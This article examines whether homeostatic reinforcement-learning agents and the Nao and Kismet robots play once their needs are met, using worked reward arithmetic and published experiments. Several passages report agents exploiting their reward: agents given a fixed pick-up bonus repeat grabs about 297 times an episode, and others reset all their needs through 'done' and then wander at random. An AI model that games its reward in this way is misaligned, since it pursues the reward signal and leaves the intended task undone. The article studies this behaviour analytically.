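The modeller chooses n and m. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance from the set point. If n is 2 and m is 1, it is the sum of the squared distances, which several of the trained agents described below use. Keramati and Gutkin argue for making n larger than m, so that the drive climbs more and more steeply as the body moves away from its set point. A given meal then earns a bigger reward when the agent is hungrier, which matches the finding that rats work harder for food when they are more deprived of it. (They also point out that a drive of this kind is equivalent to "surprise", the quantity that active inference agents try to keep low.)

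The drive cannot fall below zero, whatever values the modeller picks, so an agent exactly at its set point can earn a reward of at most zero, which it gets by staying there. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a thirsty agent pecks a key for water until its water level reaches the set point, then stops.

Keramati and Gutkin's main result concerns total reward over time. Like most reinforcement learning agents, theirs gives less weight to later rewards, multiplying each by a discount factor γ (a number below 1) for every step of delay. If the drive starts at D₀ and then takes the values D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, the total is

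(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change its starting drive, so it can increase the total only by shrinking the sum in the last bracket. That sum is all its future drive, with later values again counting for less. The agent therefore maximises reward by keeping its body as close to its set points as possible, for as much of the time as possible.

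This result depends on discounting. Suppose a drive of 400 can either fall to 100 and then to 0, or rise to 900 and then fall to 0. Without discounting, both routes give a total reward of 400, because the agent later recovers the reward it loses when the drive rises. With γ = 0.9, the direct route gives 300 + 0.9 × 100 = 390, while the detour gives −500 + 0.9 × 900 = 310.

One of Keramati and Gutkin's reviewers objected that an animal whose body temperature reaches 45°C can never return to normal, so discounting solves a problem that exists only in the model. Another remarked that the definition of drive already assumes the link between reward and stability. These criticisms matter to anyone who wants to treat an artificial agent as a model of an animal, but otherwise they matter little, because a programmer can give an agent this reward.

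### Rest or play: a worked example

Suppose an agent has a single internal variable, energy, with a set point of 100. Its drive is the squared distance between its energy and 100. It has no food within reach and can either rest, which uses 1 unit of energy, or play, which uses 2.

At an energy of 80, the drive is 20² = 400. Resting takes the energy to 79 and the drive to 21² = 441, for a reward of −41. Playing takes the energy to 78 and the drive to 22² = 484, for a reward of −84. The table gives the rewards at other energy levels, with and without an extra reward of 10 for play.

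| Energy | Rest | Play | Play with a bonus of 10 | Better choice with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 9 | 16 | 26 | Play |
| 100 | −1 | −4 | 6 | Play |
| 90 | −21 | −44 | −34 | Rest |
| 80 | −41 | −84 | −74 | Rest |

Without the bonus, the agent earns more reward by resting than by playing, both at its energy set point of 100 and at every level below it. Playing earns 3 less than resting at 100 and 43 less at 80. The difference is 2x + 3 for an agent x units below its set point, so it grows with hunger.

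An overfed agent does better to play, because using up energy brings it closer to its set point of 100. This resembles the old theory that play discharges surplus energy, and it has a similar weakness, because any other activity that used 2 units of energy, such as shivering or walking in circles, would earn the same reward of 16. The preference for play also disappears before the agent reaches its set point. At an energy level of 101, it earns 1 for resting and nothing for playing.

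### Adding a bonus

The extra 10 in the table is a simple novelty bonus. With it, the agent plays at 100 and rests at 80. It switches from play to rest between 97 and 96, because 10 exceeds 2x + 3 only while the agent is at most 3 units short. The agent therefore plays when it is satiated and stops when it is hungry, as animals in a relaxed field do, although nothing in the formula represents pleasure.

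The sudden switch between 97 and 96 is less like an animal's behaviour, but easy to smooth out. Many learning programs choose actions at random, giving better actions higher probabilities. Suppose that the odds of playing rather than resting are e^(d/5), where d is the reward for play minus the reward for rest. The agent then plays about 80 per cent of the time at 100, 35 per cent at 95, 7 per cent at 90 and almost never at 80. This arithmetic alone produces a gradual decline like the one the feeding experiments suggest, so such a decline would not be evidence of anything more.

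The result depends on squaring the distance. If the drive were the plain distance from 100, the reward before any bonus would be exactly 1 lower for play than for rest at every level at or below the set point. A bonus of 10 would then keep the agent playing while it starved.

Keramati and Gutkin use a very similar bonus to explain overeating. They suppose that food high in fat, sugar or salt gives an extra reward T, however full the agent is. In their simulation, an agent given ordinary food settles at its set point, and one given the tastier food settles above it. They show that, with a squared drive, adding T has the same effect as making the agent underestimate how full it is.

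The same algebra works for play, except that the error goes the other way because play uses energy. With the bonus, the agent values play exactly as it would without the bonus if it had 2.5 more units of energy. For example, a satiated agent at 100 values play as if it were slightly overfed at 102.5, where playing would reduce the drive from 2.5² to 0.5², for a reward of 6.

Observing the agent's choices cannot show whether "pleasure" or "curiosity" is the right name for the 10 in the example, because the agent makes the same choices whichever name we use. Someone might call it the agent's pleasure in playing because Keramati and Gutkin associate T with the "hedonic aspect" of food.

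The bonus lies outside Keramati and Gutkin's theory, which covers only rewards that restore some internal variable. They list rewards for novelty and company as a challenge for future work. A designer could stay within the theory by giving the agent a play reserve, like that of the robot that came out of the cupboard eager to play. Whether hunger then makes play less rewarding depends on the formula for drive. With squared distances, each need contributes separately to the drive, so refilling the play reserve earns the same reward however hungry the agent is. With straight-line distance, hunger lowers the reward for play. Leaving aside the energy that play uses, an agent whose play reserve is 3 units short and whose energy is at its set point can reduce its drive from 3 to 0 by playing. If its energy is also 4 units short, playing reduces the drive only from 5 to 4, so the reward falls from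 3 to 1. As an example of such competition between needs, Keramati and Gutkin note that people do not play chess on an empty stomach.

### Looking more than one step ahead

The worked example ignores what happens after each choice, but an expected meal can change which choice is best. Suppose an agent at 80 has a discount factor of 0.9 and knows that a meal on the next step will bring it back to 100. If it rests while it waits, it loses 41 and then gains 441, which is worth 396.9 after discounting, for a total of 355.9. If it plays, it loses 84, gets the bonus of 10 and then gains 484, which is worth 435.6 after discounting, for a total of 361.6. The hungry agent should now play, because the larger reward from the meal offsets nearly all of the extra loss from playing, and the bonus more than covers the rest.

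If food is in front of it, the agent should eat first. Eating earns a reward of 400 immediately, and the agent can play afterwards, when it is full. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals, too, will do what brings the body closer to its set point before what takes it further away. In an agent that looks ahead, hunger therefore suppresses play most strongly when the agent can act to reduce its hunger. The underfed fawns could graze, and they grazed more and played less.

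A constant bonus is also unrealistic, because a novelty bonus normally shrinks as the agent gets used to an activity. Once the bonus fell below 3, the agent in the example would rest even at 100. It would soon stop playing with a familiar toy, whereas the turtle at the National Zoo kept banging its basketball around for years.

The example also leaves out uncertainty. If an agent at its set point takes an even chance of gaining or losing 5 units of energy, it loses 25 in reward either way. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started at its set point and could move between two compartments that supplied the same amount of energy on average. The agent learned to prefer the one with the more predictable supply. A form of play that uses an unpredictable amount of energy would therefore need a larger bonus than one that steadily uses the same average amount.

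### What trained agents do

No published study appears to describe how a trained homeostatic agent spends its time when all its needs are satisfied. The closest result is in the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, where the simulated animal that learned to shiver at a bell consistently chose not to shiver when it was at its set point and no bell had rung. The animal had only those two options, so the result cannot show whether it would have done something more interesting if it had been able to.

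In the original theory, a satiated agent has little reason to do anything. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* points out that the agent's internal state stays fixed while it is inactive, so once it reaches its set point it can stop for good. The paper therefore introduces an agent whose body uses up its resources continuously, gets tired and needs sleep. After training, the agent's estimates of future drive were lower near whichever resource it lacked. The published maps of these estimates are all for an agent short of one resource, so they don't show the estimates of a satiated agent.

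In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) put a similar agent in a square arena with two resources. It learned to walk straight to them, and its levels of both stayed close to their set points. About 30 per cent of its actions were exploratory in both short and long runs, so it kept wandering after it had learned where everything was. But the probability of a random action did not depend on the agent's needs, so this is not the relaxed-field pattern.

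Yoshida (2018) used deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn what to do, to train agents that learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared different ways of basing reward on bodily needs and found that basing it on the change in drive worked best.

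Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained simulated four-legged animals to control their own joints and collect red and blue food balls, which supplied two different nutrients. Each time an animal caught a ball, they recorded whether it was above or below its set point for each nutrient. Animals with an ordinary metabolism chose the colour they lacked. Animals that could use a surplus of one nutrient to make up for a shortage of the other ate only when they were short of both. This is the most direct evidence of how satiation affects a trained agent's behaviour, but it covers only eating. One ball supplied enough of a nutrient to last about 33 seconds of simulated time, so the animals probably had some time to spare between meals when food was close by, but the study does not report how they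 spent it.

These animals also had a reason to keep still, because the program subtracted a little reward for the force they used in their joints and for tilting their bodies. Their nutrients ran down at the same rate however much they moved. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, discouraged activity more directly. The agent could rest or choose one of three sources, only one of which held food at any time. To make the agent's behaviour easier to see on a graph, Yoshida added a small penalty for every choice except resting.

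That agent would otherwise have had plenty of opportunity for idle activity. Its energy fell by 0.05 on each step, a feed added 0.12, and the right source delivered food nine times out of ten, so an agent that always knew where the food was would need to choose that source on only about 46 per cent of steps. Trying an empty source used no more energy than resting, so without the penalty both would have earned the same immediate reward. A researcher looking for play would have to remove such penalties, or at least vary them, before concluding that satiated agents prefer to rest.

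The agent in *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* had a wider choice of activities in Crafter, an open-ended game-like world that researchers use to test learning agents. With homeostasis as its only aim, it learned to find food, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters. This is strong evidence that simple bodily needs can produce varied behaviour. But these skills all help the agent survive, and the study's summary does not relate them to how hungry or thirsty the agent was at the time.

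Research on homeostatic agents has mostly treated exploration as a way to meet needs. In a 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues give the example of an agent that has found water and must keep drinking there while still searching for food. To help such agents explore, they suggest adding intrinsic motivation, meaning rewards for visiting unexplored states or making prediction errors. This would add a novelty bonus like the one in the worked example, although they do not propose it as a way to produce play.

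*Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (Horibe and Yoshida, 2024) discusses whether active exploration could develop from homeostasis alone in an agent that has learned to adapt to new surroundings. Yoshida's 2025 experiment gives this idea some support. Agents that could remember past events and sense their own previous action learned to look for food when it moved, and they survived longer than simpler agents. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) instead makes exploration a need in its own right. Some of its agents could also reset their needs without doing anything to satisfy them.

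### Busy without playing

A satiated agent can act because it expects a need it does not yet have. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which rats received a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. At first the rats' temperature dropped sharply, but over eight days the drop disappeared because they had learned to start warming themselves at the signal. When the researchers gave the signal without the injection, the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent did the same. Warming up temporarily moved it away from its set point, but reduced the total deviation once the alcohol took effect.

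One of Keramati and Gutkin's reviewers argued that this was nothing new because, in Berridge's theory of incentive salience, animals respond to cues they have learned to value even when they lack nothing. Keramati and Gutkin replied that, as they read the theory, an animal's current need determines how strongly a cue motivates it, so a rat at normal temperature would have no reason to respond. Both explanations trace the activity to something the rat has learned about a bodily need, so the activity is not play under either one. A later paper, *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis*, models how such preparations build up gradually.

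Full agents may also go on eating in case they run short. In the simplest simulation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), an agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10 per cent chance of becoming low on each step. The agent could eat, which made its energy high, or pass the food to a partner. If its reward depended only on its own energy, its best policy was always to eat, even when its energy was already high, because passing the food left it at risk of running low. The design exaggerates this effect because the agent could neither rest nor overeat.

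Yoshida and Man also tested agents whose drive included half of their partner's drive, and these agents learned to share. When such an agent had high energy and a hungry partner, it fed the partner. The agent would have counted as satiated by its own energy alone, but its total drive was well above zero.

Sometimes the best way back to a set point is to move further from it first. Yoshida and colleagues' 2025 review gives the example of a fever, which raises body temperature above normal but helps fight infection. An agent with several connected internal variables might similarly push one off target to bring another under control later, even if the reason isn't obvious at the time.

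All these activities serve a need, so they fail Burghardt's first criterion. Cases in which an agent gathers information will be harder to judge. An agent like Yoshida's, whose food moves from time to time, might keep trying empty sources while it is full. That would look aimless, but it could help the agent find its next meal sooner.

An experimenter could distinguish play from checking for food by removing the future need, for example by supplying food automatically whenever the agent's energy fell. Checking would then be pointless and should die out, whereas play should continue. The agent would need time to learn that its circumstances had changed. The rats' habit of warming themselves weakened only after four sessions in which the signal came without the alcohol. Until then, they kept doing something useless that met no current need, although they were not playing.

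## Grid-world agents with needs to explore, grasp and open

An agent with several needs can repeatedly satisfy one while the others go unmet, which may look a lot like play to an observer. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer trained agents that needed to see new views, pick things up and open doors, and rewarded them for relieving these needs. Some agents spent whole episodes picking up and dropping a key. Others, which could reset their needs at will, moved almost at random with every need close to zero.

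### The task and the three needs

Most of the experiments used DoorKey-8x8, a small grid game. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square in the next room. The agent can turn left or right, move forward, pick up, drop, open or close a door, or choose "done", which normally does nothing. Reaching the goal ends the episode and earns a separate task reward, which is larger the sooner the agent arrives. Otherwise the episode stops after 640 steps.

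Each need is a number from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little on every step. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, picking something up sets the need to grasp to zero, and opening a door sets the need to open to zero. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the reward is the fall in drive. For example, picking something up immediately gives a reward of 0.5² = 0.25.

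Waiting does not increase the net reward from a pick-up. If the need to grasp first grows from 0.5 to 1, the pick-up earns 1, but the agent has already lost 0.75 while the need was growing, so its net gain is still 0.25. Over a whole episode, these gains and losses add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. Since the drive cannot fall below zero, relieving needs can earn the agent at most 0.75 per episode, however often it does so. The same limit holds when later rewards count for less.

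Metoyer wanted to know whether this limit would stop agents from exploiting the reward. When each event instead earned a fixed bonus with no limit, agents in all 20 training runs exploited it by picking things up about 297 times an episode, for a total reward of about 77.

### Picking up the same key again and again

Despite the limit, in some runs the agent never learned to reach the goal and kept picking up the key instead. This happened more often as Metoyer made the needs grow faster.

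| Steps for a need to grow from 0 to 1 | Runs that ended in repetition |
|---|---|
| 640 | 0 of 20 |
| 160 | 0 of 20 |
| 80 | 0 of 10 |
| 60 | 4 of 20 |
| 40 | 9 of 20 |
| 30 | 18 of 20 |
| 20 | 9 of 10 |

A run counted as repetition if, near the end of training, the agent was picking things up or toggling doors more than five times an episode and had not solved the task. In replays of the agents with the fastest-growing needs, the need to open stayed at its maximum, which shows that they were not toggling the door. They tried to pick something up 137 to 184 times an episode, and picking up and dropping made up about half to two-thirds of their actions. These figures count attempts, so it is unknown how often the agents got hold of the key.

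This activity meets some of Burghardt's criteria for play, at least on the surface. Picking up a key and dropping it again is an incomplete version of using it to open a door. The agent repeats it, is rewarded for it and gets no closer to the goal. But the agent is nowhere near a relaxed field. In the replays, the need to grasp averaged between 0.10 and 0.33, while the need to explore averaged at least 0.90 and the need to open 1.00. The average drive was therefore at least 1.8, more than twice its starting value. (A fault in the replay program affected the first episode for each agent, and Metoyer could not work out by how much. A later check without the fault also found that these agents earned far less than 0.75.)

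The agents' other needs were not satisfied, so their grasping would not count as play under satiated needs even if the need to grasp were treated as a play reserve, like that of the robot in the cupboard. The table also shows that these agents repeated themselves more as their needs became more pressing, which is the opposite of what the feeding experiments would suggest.

Repetition was also a poor way to earn reward. The replayed agents lost between 1.27 and 1.54 in reward per episode from their needs, because the two needs they neglected kept growing. Metoyer suspected that agents settled into repetition before they had discovered the goal, but starting some of them in the goal's room early in training did not reduce repetition. Ten of 20 runs ended in repetition with this head start, compared with 9 of 20 without it.

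A technical setting called advantage normalisation mattered much more. The agents learned by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that usually uses this setting to rescale its estimates of how well each action turned out. When needs took 40 steps to grow from 0 to 1, 27 of 60 runs ended in repetition with the setting on, and none of 60 did with it off.

Metoyer tried a second task, KeyCorridorS3R1, in which the agent must pick up a ball. Early in training, some agents picked up the key dozens of times an episode, but nearly all stopped as they learned the task, and none of the 80 runs ended in repetition. Play often fades as animals mature, so this alone would not rule out play. But together with the high needs and the effect of normalisation, it makes the repetition look like a failure to learn.

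### Resetting every need at once

For another group of agents, Metoyer made "done" reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 training runs then produced an agent that solved DoorKey. Without the reset, 71 of 80 matched runs did, and the other nine ended in repetition. On the second task, none of 20 runs succeeded with the reset and all 20 succeeded without it.

The agents with a reset kept their needs very low. When Metoyer replayed them after training, their average drive was between 0.018 and 0.043, and they earned at least 93 per cent of the maximum reward available from relieving needs. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. They usually kept going until time was nearly up, and an observer might well describe them as contented.

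However, their choices were close to random. Metoyer measured this with entropy, which reaches its maximum of 1.946 when all seven actions are equally likely. The median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four sets of runs with a reset, and between 0.07 and 1.14 in the matched runs without one.

These agents mainly learned how often to press "done". With normalisation on, they pressed it on about 6 per cent of steps when a need took 160 steps to grow from 0 to 1, and on 27 per cent when it took 40. An agent choosing at random would press it on 14 per cent. At either growth rate, each need had time to reach only about 0.1 on average between presses.

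The rest of the agents' movement was not play, even though their needs were low. They turned, stepped and grabbed nearly at random, with no recurring pattern, and these movements were not a modified version of any serious behaviour. There is also no sign that the agents found the movements rewarding, since they had not come to favour them over the alternatives.

An untrained PPO agent normally starts out choosing actions almost at random, and these agents never stopped, so satisfaction did not free them to move about either. They received their needs as an input, so in principle they could have learned to act differently when their needs were high than when they were low. But because they kept resetting their needs, they had little experience of high ones.

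In training, all but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 27,000 of 2 million steps. Of the 77 that reached it and ended up failing, only 7 had made noticeable progress on the task before getting worse. The other 70 seem to have reached the goal by chance without learning how to get back to it. The training records therefore do not support the idea that the agents lost interest in the task because they were satisfied.

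Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the frequent small rewards for pressing "done" may drown out the rare one for reaching the goal. A random agent would press "done" about 91 times in a full episode, which is enough to keep its needs low before it has learned anything, and each press brings a small reward at once.

The reward itself did not favour aimless wandering. Metoyer calculated the best behaviour for a smaller grid with only the needs to grasp and open, which was to press "done" once or twice and still reach the goal within 13 steps. All 20 runs also solved the full task when each press carried a penalty of 0.1, whereas 17 of 20 failed with a penalty of 0.01. Like the robot with a full battery and an unfinished delivery, these agents were not in a relaxed field, because the task reward was still available throughout.

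### What the need to explore contributed

In Metoyer's early experiments, agents with all three needs seemed to explore better than other agents. But the needs to grasp and open also rewarded two steps of the task, fetching the key and opening the door, so these agents had help unrelated to exploring.

When Metoyer kept only the need to explore, the advantage disappeared. Agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs when the need took 640 steps to grow from 0 to 1, and in none when it took 160 steps. Agents with only the task reward also solved it in 11 of 20 runs, so the faster-growing need seems to have been worse than no need. Agents given a simpler novelty bonus, which rewarded them for things they had not yet seen in the current episode, solved it in 17 of 20.

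Agents did not learn faster when their needs grew back after being relieved, either. Agents whose needs took 160 steps to grow from 0 to 1 first solved the task after a median of about 312,000 training steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew back, a difference small enough to be chance. The three needs apparently helped because the agent received a reward once for each useful step.

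Despite these results, exploration may still be useful in DoorKey. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found that agents learned the same task sooner when rewarded for visiting rarely seen states.

The need to explore is also an odd way to produce play at satiation. The need starts at 0.5, and five new views in quick succession reduce it almost to zero, after which a sixth earns almost no reward. The agent therefore has less reason to explore the more new things it has recently seen. Surplus resource theory would predict more exploratory play once needs are met, so even if this agent had explored very well, its exploration would not have been an example of such play.

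Other rewards for curiosity can keep an agent busy without teaching it much. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which agents were rewarded for encountering things they could not predict. They learned to get through a maze far more slowly when it contained a television whose channels they could change at random. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves a related result for an imaginary machine. At the start, the agent can either find out whether an alarm will ever ring or keep a display of random digits and colours switched on. Several standard rewards for novelty or surprise favour the display, although it teaches the agent nothing new about how the machine works. The paper calls this option "play" mode, but the agent would choose it because of the reward formula, regardless of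 whether it had needs or had satisfied them.

### Recording needs along with behaviour

Metoyer's labels show that counting repetitions can be misleading. Metoyer classed agents as repeating themselves if they made more than five pick-ups an episode, but many of these agents had never learned the task. In one set of runs with only the task reward, agents that had learned nothing still averaged more than five pick-ups an episode, because long episodes give even a clumsy agent many chances to grab the key. Metoyer later tightened the rule and excluded agents with a reset from the count.

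Requiring the behaviour to have no obvious function would not have solved the problem, because the agents that kept grabbing the key and those that wandered at random both achieved nothing. Many researchers' definitions of play would not help much either. Miller (2017), in *Creating a common terminology for play behavior to increase cross-disciplinary research*, compared definitions from sixteen experts. Eight included a lack of immediate benefit and seven included repetition, but only six included the player's good health or welfare, and all six came from people who study non-human animals.

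In dogs, repetitive behaviour with no obvious function can be a sign of distress. *Stress in Free-Roaming and Shelter-Housed Dogs* describes pacing, circling and bar-biting as widely recognised signs of chronic stress and frustration. These movements are rigid, which helps distinguish them from play. Metoyer's replays recorded how often the agents tried to pick up the key but not how much their movements varied, so the replays cannot show whether the agents' repeated attempts were equally rigid.

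Rock juggling in otters is a harder case. Captive otters lie on their backs and pass stones rapidly between their paws, which is usually regarded as play. In *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*, Allison, Reed and colleagues (2020) watched about 50 otters and found that they juggled roughly one and a half times as often when more than two hours had passed since a feed. They suggest that juggling may be misdirected foraging. However, cameras in one group's den showed no effect of hunger, and an earlier study found that the movements vary too much to be a simple compulsion. The researchers also had to infer hunger from feeding times, which is unnecessary with an artificial agent.

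An agent that kept dropping and re-grabbing the key while all three of its needs were near zero would be a much better candidate for play, because picking up the key would bring it almost no reward. It would also have to do this more often than a random agent, and less often as its needs grew.

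## Two robots with internal needs: Nao's pleasure hormone and Kismet's drive for toys

Metoyer's agents had to learn how to meet their needs, and much of their odd behaviour came from failing to learn. Two earlier robots followed hand-written rules, so it is easier to work out what they would do with their needs met. In 2016, researchers gave simulated pleasure to a Nao, a small humanoid robot. In the late 1990s, Kismet, a robot head with a movable face, had a drive for stimulation that toys satisfied.

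### Hunger, thirst and pleasure in a Nao

In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) put a Nao robot in a walled pen two metres square and gave it two internal variables, energy and hydration. Each variable ranged from 0 to 100, and its deficit was the distance below its set point of 100. Red plastic balls served as food and green ones as drink. Each bite or sip reduced the matching deficit by 10, and the balls never ran out. The energy variable was separate from the robot's real battery, which the researchers recharged between runs.

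Each deficit grows by 0.1 every quarter of a second, and the robot counts as dead when either one reaches 100. If both start at 20, the robot has 200 seconds to find both food and drink.

The strength of its hunger or thirst is

motivation = deficit + deficit × α × cue

The cue is the apparent size of the largest matching ball in the camera's view, or zero if there is none. The simulated pleasure sets α, which controls how much the sight of a ball matters.

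Suppose the robot has a food deficit of 50 and a drink deficit of 60, and can see a food ball with a cue of 1 but no drink. Its thirst is 60. If α is 0.1, its hunger is 55, so it goes to look for drink. If α is 0.35, its hunger is 67.5, so it eats. More pleasure thus makes the robot more likely to use whatever is in front of it. Lewis and Cañamero present this as a link between liking and wanting, which Berridge separates. The robot does not learn from pleasure, as it would if pleasure were a reward.

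They tested three kinds of simulated pleasure:

- Pleasure from meeting a need. The program releases a "hormone" when a deficit starts to improve. A bite adds 16 units to a background level of 10, and half of the extra disappears in 3.3 seconds. The hormone level divided by 100 gives α.
- Constant pleasure. The program holds α at 0.1, 0.35 or 0.6 whatever happens to the robot. Lewis and Cañamero compare this to the effect of a drug or an illness.
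- Pleasure from the act of eating or drinking. In some runs, one of the two resources releases 40 extra units of hormone each time the robot consumes it. They liken this to food tasting good, because the extra amount does not depend on how much the food reduces the deficit.

### When pleasure helped and when it did harm

Lewis and Cañamero ran the robot ten times in each condition, for up to six minutes per run. In their first experiment, four balls of each colour were in easy view around the walls. In the second, a box blocked the middle of the pen, with all the food on one side and all the drink on the other.

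| Simulated pleasure | Discomfort in the open pen | Discomfort in the divided pen | Deaths in the divided pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, α = 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 of 10 |
| Constant, α = 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 of 10 |
| Constant, α = 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 of 10 |
| From meeting a need | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 of 10 |

Discomfort is an average of the two deficits, weighted toward the larger one, and it reaches 100 when the robot dies. No robot died in the open pen, where more pleasure meant less discomfort.

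In the divided pen, both extremes of α caused problems. With α at 0.1, the robot left each resource before it had taken enough to last through the search for the other. With α at 0.6, it tended to linger over a resource, or detour to one, while its other deficit came close to the fatal limit. It could therefore die more often than the robot with α at 0.35, even though its average discomfort was the lowest.

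Constant, moderate pleasure, unrelated to meeting needs, therefore gave the best survival. With ten runs per condition, the difference between nine deaths and two is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between two, four and five could easily be. Lewis and Cañamero also point out that they had not tuned the hormone to perform well. The hormone had the advantage of rising only during a meal, so it kept the robot eating or drinking for longer without making it easier to distract during a search than the robot with α at 0.1.

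The third experiment had six food balls but only two drink balls, and each bite or sip was reduced to 7 units. Four of ten robots died when pleasure came only from meeting needs, compared with one when drinking brought extra pleasure. Average discomfort also fell, from 57.6 to 50.1. This is the clearest case where pleasure unrelated to need seemed to help robots survive, because the extra hormone kept them drinking for longer once they found a drink. But if the extra pleasure had no effect, a difference in deaths at least this large would still occur in about three out of ten such comparisons.

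When the plentiful food gave extra pleasure, three robots died, two of them from thirst, and thirst was the larger deficit even more of the time. In one run, the drink deficit came dangerously close to the limit. Yet average discomfort fell to 52.2, which Lewis and Cañamero had not expected. They attribute this to the robot eating for longer, becoming thirstier, and then drinking for longer when it reached the drink. They also warn that such a robot could find something very pleasurable that does little for its needs.

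### Why the full robot stands still

The motivation formula can also be written as

motivation = deficit × (1 + α × cue)

Lewis and Cañamero multiply pleasure by need, so if the deficit is zero, the motivation is also zero, however large α is. With α at 0.6 and a cue of 1, pleasure adds 30 to the robot's hunger when the deficit is 50, and 3 when the deficit is 5. By contrast, Keramati and Gutkin's bonus for tasty food could make a full agent go on eating because they added it to the reward.

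The robot wanders, looks around and walks towards a ball only as part of its hunger and thirst behaviours, which switch off when motivation is too low. Its only other behaviours are getting up after a fall and returning to a neutral posture. Just after its last necessary bite, the robot would have plenty of pleasure hormone, but it would stand still until one of its deficits had grown enough to get it moving again.

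This conclusion comes from the formula and the list of behaviours, not from watching a satiated robot. In the experiments, one deficit grew while the robot dealt with the other, and even the lowest average discomfort was 27.1, so both needs can rarely, if ever, have been fully met at the same time.

The extra pleasure from eating or drinking cannot start play either, because the robot has to be hungry or thirsty before it will eat or drink. The pleasure prolongs consumption that a need has already started.

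A designer could change this by adding a toy and a third motivation, to play, with a fixed value of, say, 5 in place of a deficit. The robot would then approach the toy whenever its hunger and thirst were both weaker than its motivation to play. Pleasure could make this more likely. With a cue of 1, the motivation to play would be 5.5 at the background hormone level and 6.3 just after a bite, although most of that increase would disappear within ten seconds. The fixed 5 would still be what made play possible at satiation, much like the bonus of 10 in the earlier example of resting and playing.

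### Kismet's drive for stimulation

Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a robot "infant" that would get a human caretaker to look after it. It had cameras for eyes and could move its eyebrows, ears, eyelids and mouth. In *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using "emotions", "drives" and facial expressions*, Breazeal (1998) gave it four drives, for company, stimulation, security and rest. Later versions left out security.

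Kismet's drives ran from −2000 to 2000, with a satisfied range around zero, unlike Keramati and Gutkin's drive, which is zero at the set point and positive everywhere else. When nothing stimulated the robot, its stimulation drive rose towards the end that Breazeal labelled "bored". Watching a moving toy brought the drive back down. If the toy moved too fast or came too close, the drive fell past the satisfied range towards the opposite end, labelled "confused" in the early papers and "overwhelmed" in later ones.

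Breazeal and Scassellati, in *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*, describe a run with a slinky, a loose plastic spring. Kismet began with its stimulation drive in the bored range and a sad expression. After 5 seconds, the experimenter began moving the slinky gently, and the drive returned to the satisfied range while Kismet's face showed interest. From 75 to 105 seconds, the experimenter swept the slinky about vigorously. Kismet's face showed growing fear, and some anger once the drive passed −1600. The experimenter paused to let the drive recover, then moved the slinky gently again, and Kismet's look of interest returned. At 150 seconds, the experimenter stopped moving the slinky for good, the drive rose again, and the sad expression came back.

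These expressions were meant to make a person change what they were doing. In the version that *Sociable Machines* (Breazeal, 2000) describes, Kismet could also help itself by looking around for a toy when understimulated and by closing its eyes or turning away when overwhelmed. It slept only when it was tired or a drive had reached its limit, and sleep brought all its drives back to the satisfied range. Metoyer's agents could also reset all their needs at once, but they could do it at any time.

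### Play that relieves a need

In the early papers, the behaviour that relieved the stimulation drive was called "Play with Toys" or simply "Play". The more bored Kismet was, the more strongly its drive favoured this behaviour, but something also had to be moving in front of the cameras for it to start. The stimulation drive is the play reserve from the example of the robot in the cupboard, with a toy to refill it. A Kismet that had gone without toys would be readier to play afterwards, as rats are after a period without play, but only because Breazeal had made stimulation a need.

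Kismet's behaviour is difficult to classify as play because it had a definite function, which was to bring an internal variable back into range. Boredom alone would not disqualify it, since Burghardt accepts boredom as a source of play in animals. Surplus resource theory would predict more play once all its internal variables were in range, but Kismet's drive pushed it towards play most strongly when it had been deprived of stimulation.

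Kismet's other needs affected its play in different ways. Breazeal (2003) explains that when the drive for company was the active one, the program classed a toy as undesired, even if it moved at the right speed. A more urgent need can similarly displace play in animals. But if a person kept waving a toy at Kismet when it was tired, its play behaviour stayed active and prevented it from sleeping. The robot's expression became frustrated and then angry, and it fell asleep only when its fatigue was close to the maximum. A strong stimulus could keep play going without any contribution from the stimulation drive, and could even push that drive into the overwhelmed range.

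Kismet came closest to a relaxed field in its facial expressions. In *Sociable Machines*, Breazeal writes that when the robot's drives were satisfied, its face showed people that it was "poised to play". Playing with it then produced an expression of joy, whereas playing with it when it was exhausted could produce one of anger. She also states that Kismet was not conscious and so had no feelings. Even when its drives were satisfied, Kismet did not start a game alone.

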